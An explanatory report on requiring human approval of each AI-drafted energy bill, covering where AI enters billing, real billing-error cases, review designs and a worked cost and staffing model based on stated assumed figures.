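# Human approval of each AI-generated customer bill: how it works, what it costs and how it compares with sampling

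## How a customer bill is produced and where AI comes in

Human approval means that a person must approve each bill generated by artificial intelligence (AI), or each decision within it, before the company sends it to the customer. Companies adopt this safeguard when they let AI draft bills, corrections and explanations of charges, because they expect a person to stop the software's errors. How well it works depends a good deal on where AI is used in producing the bill and how errors arise there. Household energy is a useful example because a regulator and an ombudsman publish figures on its bills and several suppliers have described what they use AI for.

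### From the meter to the customer

In this invented example, a household's traditional electricity meter reads 4,250 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at the start of a 30-day period and 4,500 at the end, so the household has used 250 kWh. The supplier's billing system looks up the account's tariff, here 25p per kWh plus a standing charge of 50p a day, and calculates £62.50 for the energy and £15 for the standing charge, or £77.50 before tax. It then fills a template with the amount, the dates, the readings and some explanatory text, and sends the bill by email or post. If the customer pays the whole bill by direct debit, the supplier also sends the bank a payment request for the same amount. Suppliers produce bills in batches called bill runs, and the bills in each run are due for release together.

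The meter reading that starts this process is often missing. Smart meters send readings automatically, but a traditional meter has to be read by the customer or a meter reader. If neither provides a reading, the supplier estimates one. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, examined seven large suppliers in its *Domestic Billing Performance Assessment* (2026). It found that 81% of bills in 2024 were based on actual readings when first issued, rising to 89% after reconciliation, when real readings replace estimates.

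An estimate is legitimate and may be close to actual use. But if estimates are too low for several months, the whole shortfall is added to the next bill based on a real reading. If the supplier assumed 250 kWh in each of three months and the household used 350, that bill includes an extra 300 kWh, or £75. Good Egg Energy's *Special Dispute Situations*, a page from an electricity retailer's staff manual, explains how employees should handle the resulting complaint. They should compare the estimated bills with actual use, work out the true consumption over the whole period, and offer to spread the catch-up amount over time.

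A back-bill charges for past energy use that the supplier failed to bill correctly at the time. British rules generally stop suppliers from recovering charges for energy used more than 12 months earlier. Fuse Energy's *Ofgem issues fresh guidance on energy back bills* describes the main exception, which covers customers who have acted unreasonably, for instance by repeatedly refusing access to the meter. Ofgem found that suppliers had written off more than £172 million under these rules for almost a million customers, just under £200 each. It also found that many suppliers kept weak records of when they relied on an exception. Drafting a back-bill can therefore involve judging the customer's conduct as well as calculating the charge.

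### What AI generates along the way

Different kinds of AI can be used at nearly all of these points. Statistical forecasting suits estimated readings, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, generate explanations and replies.

| Stage | What AI may generate | What a defect looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading | An estimated reading | Consumption too low for months, then a large catch-up bill |
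| Tariff | A match between account and tariff | Wrong unit rate or standing charge |
| Calculation | In many designs, nothing: fixed rules compute the amount | Right formula, wrong inputs |
| Correction or back-bill | A proposed credit or charge, with its period and reason | Wrong period, or charges from beyond the 12-month limit |
| Document | A plain-language explanation | A correct amount with a false reason |
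| Dispute | A reply to the customer | A promise or figure that the account does not support |

Most of the AI uses that companies have described publicly fall in the last two rows. The American utility DTE offers customers a tool called BillWise AI, which forecasts the next bill and breaks a high one down into weather, usage and household behaviour. In T&D World's *How DTE Energy Is Using AI for High-Bill Calls*, a DTE billing director describes a pilot with about 500,000 residential customers, in which more than 96% of participants who used the self-service tools settled their billing question without a phone call. The figure is the company's own, and it measures avoided calls rather than whether the explanations were correct.

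Companies already send AI-drafted replies in large numbers. Kraken, a software company that grew out of the British supplier Octopus Energy, sells a tool called Magic Ink that drafts replies, which staff can edit before sending. According to Kraken's *Agentic Customer Service*, 60% of its clients' outbound emails now begin as a Magic Ink draft, and more than two million emails a month pass through the tool. Kraken's case study of Octopus says staff send 89% of message content unchanged, while Kraken's *Supercharge your service* says 89% of drafts are "sent without revisions". These figures measure different things, because an email in which an employee corrected one wrong amount counts as almost entirely unchanged in the first and as revised in the second. In a billing reply, that amount may be the only part that matters. Kraken does not report how many of the unchanged drafts were correct.

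Octopus Energy (2026) uses an assistant called Arlo to answer routine emails on topics such as payment dates and tariff renewals. In a three-month trial, Arlo handled about 8,000 emails a week, or 4% of the emails the company received from UK customers. Octopus labels the replies as AI-written and has its staff handle vulnerable customers and complex complaints.

Software that proposes corrections affects the amount billed more directly. MuniBilling, a vendor of utility billing systems, describes AI that classifies billing exceptions, applies the logic for resolving them and passes only the ambiguous ones to people. This is a sales description and gives no error rates. *Understanding AI in the energy sector*, from the Energy Ombudsman and Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, mentions that AI might help to "generate bills" but does not specify which part of a bill. Ofgem's assessment has a single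 line that lists controlled use of AI, with oversight, among good supplier practices. It is not known how much of British billing is now drafted by AI.

### Why many designs keep the language model away from the arithmetic

A fixed-rule calculation always gives the same amount for the same readings and tariff, and anyone with the tariff table can repeat it. A language model instead produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned in training, so a figure in its output is a likely continuation of the text and may not result from any multiplication.

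Entrepreneur's *The Test Every Business Should Run Before Letting AI Calculate Prices, Payments*, an opinion piece from the company Omni Calculator, recommends using a deterministic tool to compute any answer that must stay the same when the same request is run 100 times. In the recommended design, the language model extracts the inputs from a customer's question, passes them to a calculation engine, and writes a reply around the figure the engine returns. The numbers in a bill explanation have to come from the engine too, including both figures in a sentence telling the household that its bill rose by 12% because it used 40 kWh more than last month.

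Omni Calculator supports its advice with its own benchmark, ORCA, on which free-tier models scored between 48.4% (ChatGPT 5.3) and 70.4% (Grok 4.20). ChatGPT and Claude also switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 60–65% of the time when the user asked "Are you sure?". The company makes calculators and has an interest in the result. A more important limitation is that it tested only free models, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems. The case for fixed rules doesn't depend on these scores, because a supplier has to be able to show a customer or an ombudsman how it arrived at £77.50, and a formula with a tariff table allows that however good language models become.

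Fixed rules protect against arithmetic errors but little else. If the reading or the tariff table is wrong, the formula will produce the same wrong amount every time.

### Isolated and systematic errors

A defective bill has an error that matters to the customer, whether in the amount, period, tariff, identity or explanation. An error is isolated if its cause affects only that bill, and systematic if a single cause, such as a wrong tariff table, produces the same error in many bills.

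An isolated error occurred at a BMW dealership in Toronto in 2026. A customer who had bought a used X3 there looked into selling it back, and a chatbot called "Quinn" texted him an offer of C$27,162.79. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, this was exactly the amount needed to pay off his car loan. The dealership revoked the offer and, according to Entrepreneur, reinstated it only after CBC News asked for comment. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, classes the event as a chatbot malfunction. Entrepreneur instead attributes the error to a loan balance that reached the chatbot by mistake and was sent out as a price. A deterministic calculator would have passed on the same number. The remedy in such a case is to check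 what the input represents, rather than to check the sum.

In the other case, no chatbot is known to have been involved in the error. On 7 July 2026 a South Korean user of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, received a failed-payment notice for $1.67 million, and within a day an invoice for $16.6 million. He said he had no billable usage of the company's programming interface. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Acknowledges $16.6 Million Billing Error* reports Anthropic's explanation that an incorrect setting for auto-reload, the feature that tops up prepaid credit automatically, had generated invalid payment requests. The attempted charge failed and no money left the account, but the user's main credit card was blocked, and he sent about 18 emails over four days seeking confirmation that the charges were gone. Nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that AI wrote the invoice, so the case belongs to ordinary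 automated billing, where an invoice for an absurd amount can go out if no limit or person stops it.

According to the published accounts, each of these errors affected one customer, but a slightly different cause could have affected many. If the dealership's software had routinely filled the price field with the loan balance, every customer with a loan could have received a similar offer. If the wrong setting at Anthropic had been a default, it might have produced thousands of wrong invoices. A one-off error and a repeated one look the same on a single bill, and only tracing the cause will show which it is.

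A systematic error in British energy billing lasted from January 2019 to September 2024. Energy Jobline's *Suppliers cough up £7m for overbilling* reports that ten suppliers charged over 34,000 households with more than one electricity meter more than the energy price cap allowed, and that Ofgem ordered the suppliers to pay more than £7 million in refunds and compensation. The suppliers could lawfully levy several standing charges on such homes, but those charges and the unit rates together exceeded the cap. A person checking any one of these bills would probably have seen familiar charges at familiar rates.

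### How often bills are wrong

Ofgem's figures are not a defect rate, because a bill with an estimated reading may be right and a bill with an actual reading may use the wrong tariff. Ofgem left tariffs out of this assessment because it monitors them separately. It counted about 309 million bills in 2024, of which around 11 million were at least a month late.

Billing and meter reading account for about 30% of complaints to suppliers, by Ofgem's count, and 55% of the cases that go on to the Energy Ombudsman, which independently resolves disputes between customers and suppliers. The Ombudsman accepted 46,532 cases between January and June 2026 (Energy Ombudsman, 2026). Of these, 27,006 (58%) were about billing, and the number of billing cases was 15% higher than in the same months of 2025.

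That is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of bills sent each year, but complaint counts alone cannot show what share of bills are wrong. Ofgem points out that the overall cost of energy adds to dissatisfaction with bills, and that a change of tenancy or a meter mix-up can show up as a billing problem. Some customers will also pay a wrong bill without noticing, so the true defect rate could be well above the rate of disputes.

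### Three ways to review, and a running example

A company can use a few basic arrangements to have a person check AI-drafted bills before customers receive them. Under per-item approval, a person must approve every bill, or every decision within it, before release. Under exception review, a person reviews only the bills that a rule or model flags as unusual. Under sampling review, a person checks a random sample of the bill run, and the company uses the result to decide what to do with the rest.

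No supplier publishes all the figures needed for the comparison, so every figure in the running example is assumed. A supplier issues 200,000 AI-drafted bills a month, of which 1,000 are defective, so the defect rate before review (p) is 0.5%. Checking one bill takes a person 3 minutes and costs £1.50 (the review cost, c), or £30 an hour. The cost of an escaped error (K) is the average combined loss to the customer and the company when a defective bill goes out. Both p and K differ sharply between two groups of bills.

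| Group (assumed figures) | Bills a month | Share defective | Defective bills | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk: corrections, back-bills, large adjustments | 4,000 | 10% | 400 | £120 |
| Routine | 196,000 | 0.306% | 600 | £20 |
| All | 200,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | £60 on average |

If all 1,000 defective bills reached customers, the loss would be £60,000 a month. The high-risk group would account for £48,000 of that, despite making up only 2% of the bills. The number of bills is modest by British standards, since Ofgem's annual count works out at nearly 26 million a month. A K of £120 is of the same order as the average back-billing write-off of just under £200 per customer, but there is no similar figure to compare the other values with. A wrong tariff table would also distort these averages, because it could cause errors in tens of thousands of routine bills in one run.

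The remaining assumption is the reviewers' detection rate (d), the share of defective bills they stop among those they see. The example sets it at 70% when reviewers are attentive and 30% when they are not. If reviewers check every bill, 300 defective bills reach customers each month at the higher rate and 700 at the lower.

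## What a person does when approving a single bill

In the running example, a reviewer has three minutes for each bill. She opens the draft, compares it with the records it is based on and decides what to do with it. Her review protects the customer only if the billing system has kept the bill from going out automatically.

### Holding the bill

Utilities held suspicious bills for clerks to check long before anyone drafted bills with AI. The business software company SAP calls this outsorting. SAP's *Understanding Outsorting in Billing* explains that the system tests each calculated bill against rules, such as limits on the net amount or a check for estimates. A bill that fails goes onto a list of exceptions, and a clerk must inspect it on screen and either reverse it or release it. *Billing and Invoicing*, a manual for a utility billing system, explains that the limits are meant to keep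 very high bills and zero bills from reaching customers by mistake.

SAP's software can stop a bill at two points, billing and invoicing. Billing calculates the charges under one contract. Invoicing combines the charges on a customer's account, sets payments against them and produces the document the customer receives. SAP's *Outsorting in Invoicing* describes the later stop, where the system checks the gross amount and any balance carried forward. The held invoice is only a control document, and the system posts nothing to the customer's account until a clerk releases it. If the system posted the invoice first, the automatic payment run could collect the money, or the dunning run could send a reminder about an overdue payment, while the clerk was still reading.

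Outsorting is a form of exception review, since most bills pass the rules and go through without being held. Per-item approval holds every bill. Software for doing this with AI is newer but works in much the same way. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documents the approval step in a toolkit for building AI agents, programs that let a language model act through other software. When the model proposes an action the company has listed for approval, such as sending an email, the toolkit pauses the run, saves its state and waits for a person to respond. The company can hold every action of that type or write a rule that holds only some.

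Such a rule can override the reviewer's decision. The toolkit applies the rule again when the run resumes. If the action no longer needs approval, the toolkit ignores the reviewer's decision and carries out the action, even if the reviewer refused it. Suppose a supplier requires approval for refunds only on accounts with an open complaint, and the complaint closes while a refund is waiting. The customer will get the refund even if the reviewer refuses it. LangChain tells developers that the rule must always give the same result for the same action.

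### Checking the draft against its evidence

It makes sense to begin with identity, because there is little point in recalculating a bill for the wrong meter.

| Check | What the reviewer asks | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Do this customer, address and meter serial number belong together? | Account file, meter installation record |
| Period | Do the dates follow on from the last bill, and does any charge reach back more than 12 months? | Earlier bills |
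| Readings | Is each reading real or estimated, and does the opening one match the last closing one? | Meter data, customer's photographs |
| Tariff | Are these the rates the customer agreed to for these dates? | Contract, tariff table |
| Arithmetic | Do the lines produce the total? | The bill itself |
| Wording | Does the explanation fit the figures, and does it promise anything the account does not support? | The bill, account notes |

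A reviewer who sees just the bill can verify only the arithmetic and part of the wording. The arithmetic is the easiest part for a person to check, but when fixed rules compute the amount, it is also the part least likely to be wrong, so checking it often adds the least.

A corrected bill for the household in the earlier example shows the difference. After three months of estimates at 250 kWh each, the customer sends a reading of 5,300. The last real reading on file is 4,250, so the household appears to have used 1,050 kWh. An AI system drafts a corrected bill that recalculates the three months at 25p per kWh, deducts what the supplier has already billed and charges the remaining £75, with a paragraph explaining the charge. Here are some of the errors the draft might contain.

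| Error in the draft | Visible on the page? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation asks for £57, while the bill shows £75 | Yes | Comparing the two figures |
| The explanation blames a price rise, but the bill shows 25p throughout | Yes | Reading the rate lines |
| The customer's contract says 24p, so the charge is £10.50 too high | No | The contract |
| The last real reading was 4,520, and someone typed 4,250 | No | The customer's original reading or photograph |

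The mistyped opening reading is the most damaging error. With the correct reading, the household used 780 kWh, only 30 kWh more than estimated, and owes £7.50 rather than £75. A reviewer who carefully repeats every sum on the page will miss the error, because the sums use the mistyped reading.

Errors of this kind limit what reading the page can achieve. Let v be the share of defective bills whose error is visible on the page, a the share of those that the reviewer notices, and h the share of the other defective bills that she catches by consulting further records. The detection rate is then

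d = v × a + (1 − v) × h

If v is 60% (an assumption) and the reviewer reads only the bill, h is zero and the detection rate is at most 60%. At least 400 of the 1,000 defective bills in the running example would then go out. To reach the example's 70%, a reviewer who caught every error visible on the bill would also have to catch a quarter of the errors that are not visible there.

### The British Gas bills

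In *British Gas keeps issuing incorrect bills*, a letter to the British consumer organisation Which? with its reply, a customer describes months of this kind of trouble after she moved from Octopus to British Gas in January 2025. British Gas had recorded a wrong opening reading when it set up her account. It also had the wrong serial number for her gas meter, because Octopus had not entered a meter exchange in the national database. The Energy Ombudsman upheld her complaint, and British Gas issued a new bill on 20 March and paid her £125 as a goodwill gesture.

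A few months later she received another incorrect bill and had to ask for a correct one. When she left British Gas in August, her final bill again used the old serial number and the wrong opening reading. The bill was for £508.75, but she calculated that British Gas owed her about £285. Nothing in the account suggests that AI drafted any of these bills.

The final bill would probably have looked normal to a reviewer, with a serial number, an opening reading and a total that followed from them. Looking up the serial number in the national database could have reassured her if the meter exchange was missing there too. To catch the mistake, she would have needed a record that did not contain it, such as a photograph of the meter, Octopus's installation record or the corrected bill that British Gas had issued in March, which was the easiest to find because it was in the company's own files.

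The old details kept coming back, which suggests that British Gas corrected individual bills but not the data behind them. A reviewer who approves AI drafts can do the same. If she changes 4,250 to 4,520 on the household's bill but not in the account record, the next draft may well start from 4,250 again.

### Deciding, releasing and recording

After the checks, the reviewer approves the bill, edits it, rejects it or escalates it to someone with more knowledge or authority. A back-bill that depends on whether the customer blocked access to the meter may need escalation. LangChain's toolkit has built-in responses for approving, editing and rejecting, but a company has to arrange escalation itself. The toolkit also has a "respond" option for answering a question from the model. LangChain warns developers not to use it for rejections, because the model receives the message as a successful result.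 If a reviewer typed "do not issue this credit" there, the credit would be stopped, but the model might then tell the customer that the credit was on its way.

LangChain advises reviewers who edit an action to keep their changes small, because a large change can lead the model to plan again and perform the action more than once. In billing, the customer could receive a second credit. To prevent this, the toolkit adds a note for the model that a person replaced its action and that it should not repeat the original.

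When the reviewer approves the bill, the system releases it and logs her decision. A minimal log holds her name, the time and the word "approved". The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls for a fuller record, including who adopted the decision and what means of overriding it were available. One reason is that, unless the record shows what she could see, the reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure. For the £75 bill, the log would need to record whether her screen included the customer's original reading or only the draft.

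Some billing software records much less. SAP's *Unable to Add Reversal Reason/Free Text During Invoice Cancellation* describes an app that doesn't let staff enter a reason when they cancel an invoice. The app posts the cancellation and emails the form to the customer. If staff cancelled 50 invoices because of one wrong tariff table, the cancellation records would list 50 events but not their common cause.

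### One bill, several decisions

A single bill can contain an estimated reading, a change of tariff and a credit for an earlier mistake. Each is a separate decision with its own evidence, but a reviewer who presses "approve" accepts all of them, even if she has checked only one.

A bill's total can hide errors in the amounts behind it. Suppose an AI system drafts a catch-up charge of £600 and a credit of £580. The total is £20, which is well within any sensible limit and looks like an ordinary small adjustment. Both figures could be wrong, and neither a limit on the total nor a quick look at it would catch the errors.

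Billing software already separates some of these decisions. SAP's *Introducing Machine Learning in Meter Reading and Billing* treats releasing an implausible meter reading and releasing a held bill as different acts. An SAP invoice can contain several billing documents, and SAP's German training page *Einführung in das Geschäftsszenario* explains that staff can reverse one wrong document and leave the rest in place.

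In LangChain's toolkit, every action waiting for approval needs its own decision. By default, the toolkit puts the pending actions in one list, and the reviewer's program returns the decisions in the same order. A mistake in the order could attach a refusal to the wrong action. A newer mode raises a separate request for each action and uses an identifier to match each decision to its action. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

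Approving each decision in a bill separately takes longer than approving the whole bill at once, and a customer's address needs less attention than a £580 credit. A supplier could ask for separate approval of anything that changes the amount or relies on judgement, and let one approval cover the rest. But a company that says a person approves every bill may mean only that someone approves each bill as a whole, without approving the individual decisions in it.

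### The two-person rule

Banks have long required a second person for sensitive transactions. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk executive at Citigroup, describes the usual arrangement, in which a "maker" creates the payment request and a separate "checker" reviews and approves it. This is also called the four-eyes principle. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* distinguishes it from the stricter dual control, which requires both people to be present at the same time.

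Banks differ in how widely they require a second person's approval. Oracle's *Maker – Checker* describes lending software in which another user must authorise every operation. According to Bank of Scotland's *Online payment control*, the bank's business customers can require a second approver only for payments above a set amount, or have two or three people approve every payment.

Approving each AI-drafted bill resembles this rule, except that software takes the maker's place. Two people handle a bank payment and either can notice something odd, but the reviewer may be the only person who sees an AI-drafted bill before it is sent.

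Two people can still miss an obvious error. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that a payments employee missed the mistake, and so did the official who had to check the transaction before processing. A problem with the bank's account balances led a third employee to the error 90 minutes after the payment was posted. Citi would not confirm the amount and said that a payment of that size could not have gone out.

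Checkers could see that $81 trillion was wrong without consulting another record, so the case shows that they can miss even a visible error. It provides little information about how often they fail. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) reports that the bank had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion that year and 13 the year before, but calculating a detection rate would also require the number of errors that checkers stopped.

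Citigroup could reverse the entry because the money had never left the bank. It had more trouble in 2020, when it wired about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon instead of the $7.8 million in interest it meant to pay. Some of the lenders refused to return their share, which came to more than $500 million. A trial court sided with them in February 2021, but an appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2022, according to Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*. A supplier that finds an error in a household bill after the direct debit has gone through also has to get money moved back, though the sums are far smaller.

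### One at a time, by list, or before seeing the draft

One way to arrange approval is to have the reviewer open each bill on its own screen, with its evidence beside it, and decide before moving on. SAP requires something similar for one accounting task, undoing the match between a payment and the invoices it settled. Its app does not allow this in bulk, "to prevent and avoid mistakes", and SAP advises staff to check the detail screen first to see which accounts the change will affect.

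The reviewer may instead see a list of bills, select them all and approve them with one click. An answer on SAP Community, a user forum, describes posting several billing documents to the accounts at once from one app. Posting is a bookkeeping step, but the same design works for approvals. Each row has room for a name, a date and an amount, but not for the explanation or the reading history. If the reviewer selects 200 bills, the log records 200 approvals, even if she opened none of them.

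A list can reveal an error that many bills share. If a wrong tariff table has raised 150 bills by exactly 8%, a reviewer who opens them one at a time may find each one plausible, while a list sorted by tariff and percentage change puts them next to each other. Reviewers could look for patterns in the list and approve each bill on its own screen, which would keep this benefit without letting them approve many bills with one click.

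In the most demanding arrangement, the reviewer works out what the bill should say from the readings, the contract and the customer's messages before she sees the AI's draft. If her figure is £7.50 and the draft's is £75, she has to find out why. This suits cases that call for judgement, such as whether a customer acted unreasonably and must pay an old charge. It takes longer than reading a finished draft, and a company has to measure whether it catches more errors. It also depends on the evidence she receives, so if she were given the mistyped 4,250, she would arrive at £75 herself.

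In SAP's newer software, a clerk deciding whether to release a held bill sees a model's "release confidence" on the same screen. SAP's *Understanding Machine Learning for Outsorted Billing Documents* describes how the model learns from past releases and reversals. Its inputs include account data, the current and previous amounts and the average over two years. Those figures can reveal an unusual bill, but if earlier bills also used the wrong meter details, the new one may look normal. The software can also release held bills without a clerk's review when the confidence passes a set threshold.

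## What it costs to approve every bill

A reviewer needs minutes rather than seconds to look up the contract, the meter record and the earlier bills. In the running example, a supplier that promises human approval of every bill needs that much reviewer time for each of 200,000 bills a month.

### The capacity condition

Reviewers can check every bill properly only if

number of bills × review time per bill ≤ reviewer time available

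*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) writes this as V × L ≤ C and explains that when the inequality doesn't hold, some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review. If a company requires approval of every bill, none can go unreviewed, so a shortage of reviewers leads to shorter checks or late bills.

Reviewing 200,000 bills at 3 minutes each takes 10,000 hours. If a full-time employee has 120 productive hours a month (20 days of six hours), the supplier needs 84 reviewers. At £30 an hour, the work costs £300,000 a month. That is five times the £60,000 that the errors would cost if nobody reviewed the bills.

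### The cost of stopping one error

Each check costs c, and a share p × d of the checks ends with the reviewer stopping a defective bill. The cost per error stopped is therefore

c / (p × d)

With attentive reviewers, the cost per defective bill stopped is £1.50 / (0.005 × 0.7), or about £429. With inattentive reviewers it is £1,000, because the supplier pays the same £300,000 but the reviewers stop 300 defective bills instead of 700. Both figures are averages, and the cost differs greatly between the two groups of bills.

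| Group | Cost per error stopped, attentive (d = 70%) | Cost per error stopped, inattentive (d = 30%) | Average loss if the error escapes (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | £21 | £50 | £120 |
| Routine | £700 | £1,633 | £20 |
| All | £429 | £1,000 | £60 |

A back-bill probably takes longer to check than a routine bill. Even if each one took 15 minutes, attentive reviewers would stop an error in the high-risk group for about £107, less than the £120 it would cost if they missed it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a break-even rule from the same kind of comparison for data fields in financial documents.

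Each stopped error costs more as the AI improves, because the defect rate, p, is in the denominator. At a defect rate of 0.5%, an attentive team checks 286 bills for every faulty one it stops. If the rate fell to 0.1%, the team would check 1,429 bills for every faulty one it stopped, at a cost of £2,143.

The formula assumes that errors are isolated, but a wrong tariff table could make 20,000 bills wrong at once. A reviewer who recognises the problem on the first bill can stop the whole run after one check. If nobody recognises it, reviewers may approve all 20,000.

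### Good bills that reviewers refuse

A reviewer can also refuse a good bill. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which examines when a model should pass a case to a person, counts both misses and false alarms in the cost of review. In the running example, 199,000 bills a month are good. If reviewers refuse 1% of them, they hold up 1,990 bills, nearly three for every defective bill that an attentive team stops.

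If a colleague needs 15 minutes to investigate and release each of these bills, that adds about 500 hours and £15,000 a month, and raises the cost per error stopped from £429 to £450. If reviewers refuse 5% of good bills, that cost rises to £535. These figures exclude the effect on customers, who wait longer for a bill that was correct from the start.

Changing a correct bill can do more harm than rejecting it. If the reviewer recalculates a correct charge from a mistyped meter reading, the supplier has paid for a check that made the bill wrong.

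### Late bills

If all 200,000 bills arrive in one run, 84 reviewers clearing about 10,000 a day need about 20 working days. The average bill waits two weeks, and the last ones go out four weeks after the run, close to the one-month delay at which Ofgem counts a bill as late in its figures. The supplier would need 834 reviewers to release the whole run within two working days, and they would then have no bills to check for the rest of the month.

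Waiting for approval also costs money. If the average bill is £77.50 and customers pay two weeks later, the supplier has to finance £15.5 million for those two weeks. At 5% interest a year, that costs about £30,000 per run. The supplier may also recover less from a back-bill, because each week of delay can push another week of energy use past the 12-month limit. Customers who are owed a credit also wait longer for it.

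Suppliers can avoid most of this by spreading bill runs over the month. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a queue to model a team that reviews AI drafts. In its formula, the wait grows with ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use. The 84 reviewers have 10,080 hours for 10,000 hours of work, so ρ is about 99%. If bills arrive steadily, the formula still gives an average wait of only a few minutes, because together the reviewers finish a bill roughly every two seconds.

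When work arrives faster than the team can clear it, the wait grows without limit. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, errors that escape review can come back to the same team as extra work. If each takes an hour to sort out, the 300 errors that attentive reviewers miss each month take 300 hours, but the team has only 80 to spare.

If the average check slows slightly, to 3 minutes 20 seconds, the 84 reviewers finish about 181,000 bills a month and leave almost 19,000 waiting. After six months, the backlog exceeds 111,000 bills, or about 12 working days' work. A manager can hire more people, accept the delay or ask for faster checks, which is the cheapest option. Reviewers may speed up without being asked, since in Bartolucci and Vivo's model an overloaded team does best by checking fewer drafts and spending less time on each.

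### From three minutes to twenty seconds

At 20 seconds a bill, reviewing the same 200,000 bills takes 1,111 hours. The supplier needs 10 reviewers instead of 84 and pays about £33,000 instead of £300,000. If it kept all 84, they could finish in just over two days.

To see what the supplier gives up, it helps to divide the three minutes among the checks. The times below are assumptions.

| Step | Time in a 3-minute review | In a 20-second review |
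|---|---|---|
| Identity | 25 seconds | No time to open the meter installation record |
| Period | 20 seconds | No time to open earlier bills |
| Readings | 45 seconds | No time to look at meter data or photographs |
| Tariff | 35 seconds | No time to open the contract |
| Arithmetic | 15 seconds | Fits if the reviewer does little else |
| Wording | 25 seconds | A skim, if she skips the arithmetic |
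| Decision and record | 15 seconds | One click |

Judging by one study, 20 seconds is about enough to read a short paragraph and compare it with a few labels on the same screen. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports how long six experts took to check the work of Consult, a UK government AI tool that assigns themes to responses in public consultations. The median was 23 seconds per response. Responses that took 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, and those that took a minute or more averaged 138. A bill reviewer with 20 seconds can catch an explanation that contradicts the total, but she has to trust the opening reading.

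She can now stop only bills with an error visible on the page. If those are 60% of defective bills, as assumed earlier, and she notices half of them, d is 30%. Missing items, such as a credit the supplier promised on the phone, are especially likely to get past her. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that omissions are hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

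If d is 30%, the 20-second review costs £111 per error stopped, compared with £429 for the attentive three-minute review, but it lets 700 defective bills go out each month instead of 300. Going back to three minutes would cost another £267,000 and stop 400 more errors, at £667 each. That is far more than an error on a routine bill costs, so a short check, or none, may be better for those bills. For high-risk bills, the longer check costs little compared with the loss it prevents. A supplier that looks only at the average cost per error stopped will choose the short check for both.

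Some evidence from patent offices suggests that less time makes reviewers more lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

### How long people take to check AI drafts

The three-minute figure is an assumption, and the published timings come from other kinds of work, mostly medicine. In *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, four physicians took an average of 54 seconds to correct an AI-drafted summary, compared with an estimated 110 seconds to write one. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports 55 seconds for editing notes on orthopaedic patients and 81 seconds for writing them.

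The case closest to billing is in *Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system*, where AI drafted clinical notes and insurance claims. Clinicians took a median of two minutes to verify and sign the drafts for one visit, compared with 17 minutes to prepare them by hand. The study covered only one patient and 24 documents, and fixed rules had already flagged possible inconsistencies in eight of them before submission. Review took longer in *For the record*, where clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing a draft note.

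| What people checked | Time per item | Reviewers needed for 200,000 bills at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Themes on a consultation response (Makinson and colleagues) | 23 seconds (median) | 11 |
| Ophthalmic summary (*Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*) | 54 seconds (mean) | 25 |
| Clinical and billing documents (*Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic clinical decision support system*) | 2 minutes (median) | 56 |
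| Bill in the running example | 3 minutes (assumed) | 84 |
| Clinical note in simulation (*For the record*) | 4.5 minutes (mean) | 125 |

Three minutes is within this range, but the longest time in the range would require 11 times as much staffing as the shortest. The timings are also poor evidence of how many errors the reviewers caught.

A good draft doesn't always save time. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 messages that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital answered in 2024. The hospital required clinicians to review every reply before sending it. Those who kept a substantial part of the AI's draft took a median of 53 seconds to start on the reply after opening the message, compared with 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. Those who used the draft then wrote faster, and the total times were almost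 the same, at 153 and 157 seconds. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the two sets of messages may have differed. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI drafts about as good as their own reports, but review took as long as before because they still had to verify everything.

Doctors would have had to write these texts themselves, so review time replaces writing time. The same is true of a back-bill or dispute reply that an employee used to prepare. If preparing one by hand took 15 minutes and reviewing it takes 3, the supplier saves up to 12 minutes a case. Even if the AI drafts instantly, the work goes at most five times as fast. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) similarly calculates that review time alone limits GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times on GDPval, a set of professional tasks, when a person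 reviews every output.

Routine bills are different because billing software already produced them automatically. A supplier that starts approving each one saves no writing time and adds as many as 84 jobs.

The total time spent checking can also be misleading. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes a later, larger use of Consult in which experts needed 22 hours to check the results for more than 50,000 responses. That is less than 1.6 seconds per response, so they cannot have read each one. At the same pace, one person could approve all 200,000 bills in 88 hours. A company that says people checked its AI's output should also say how long they spent on each item.

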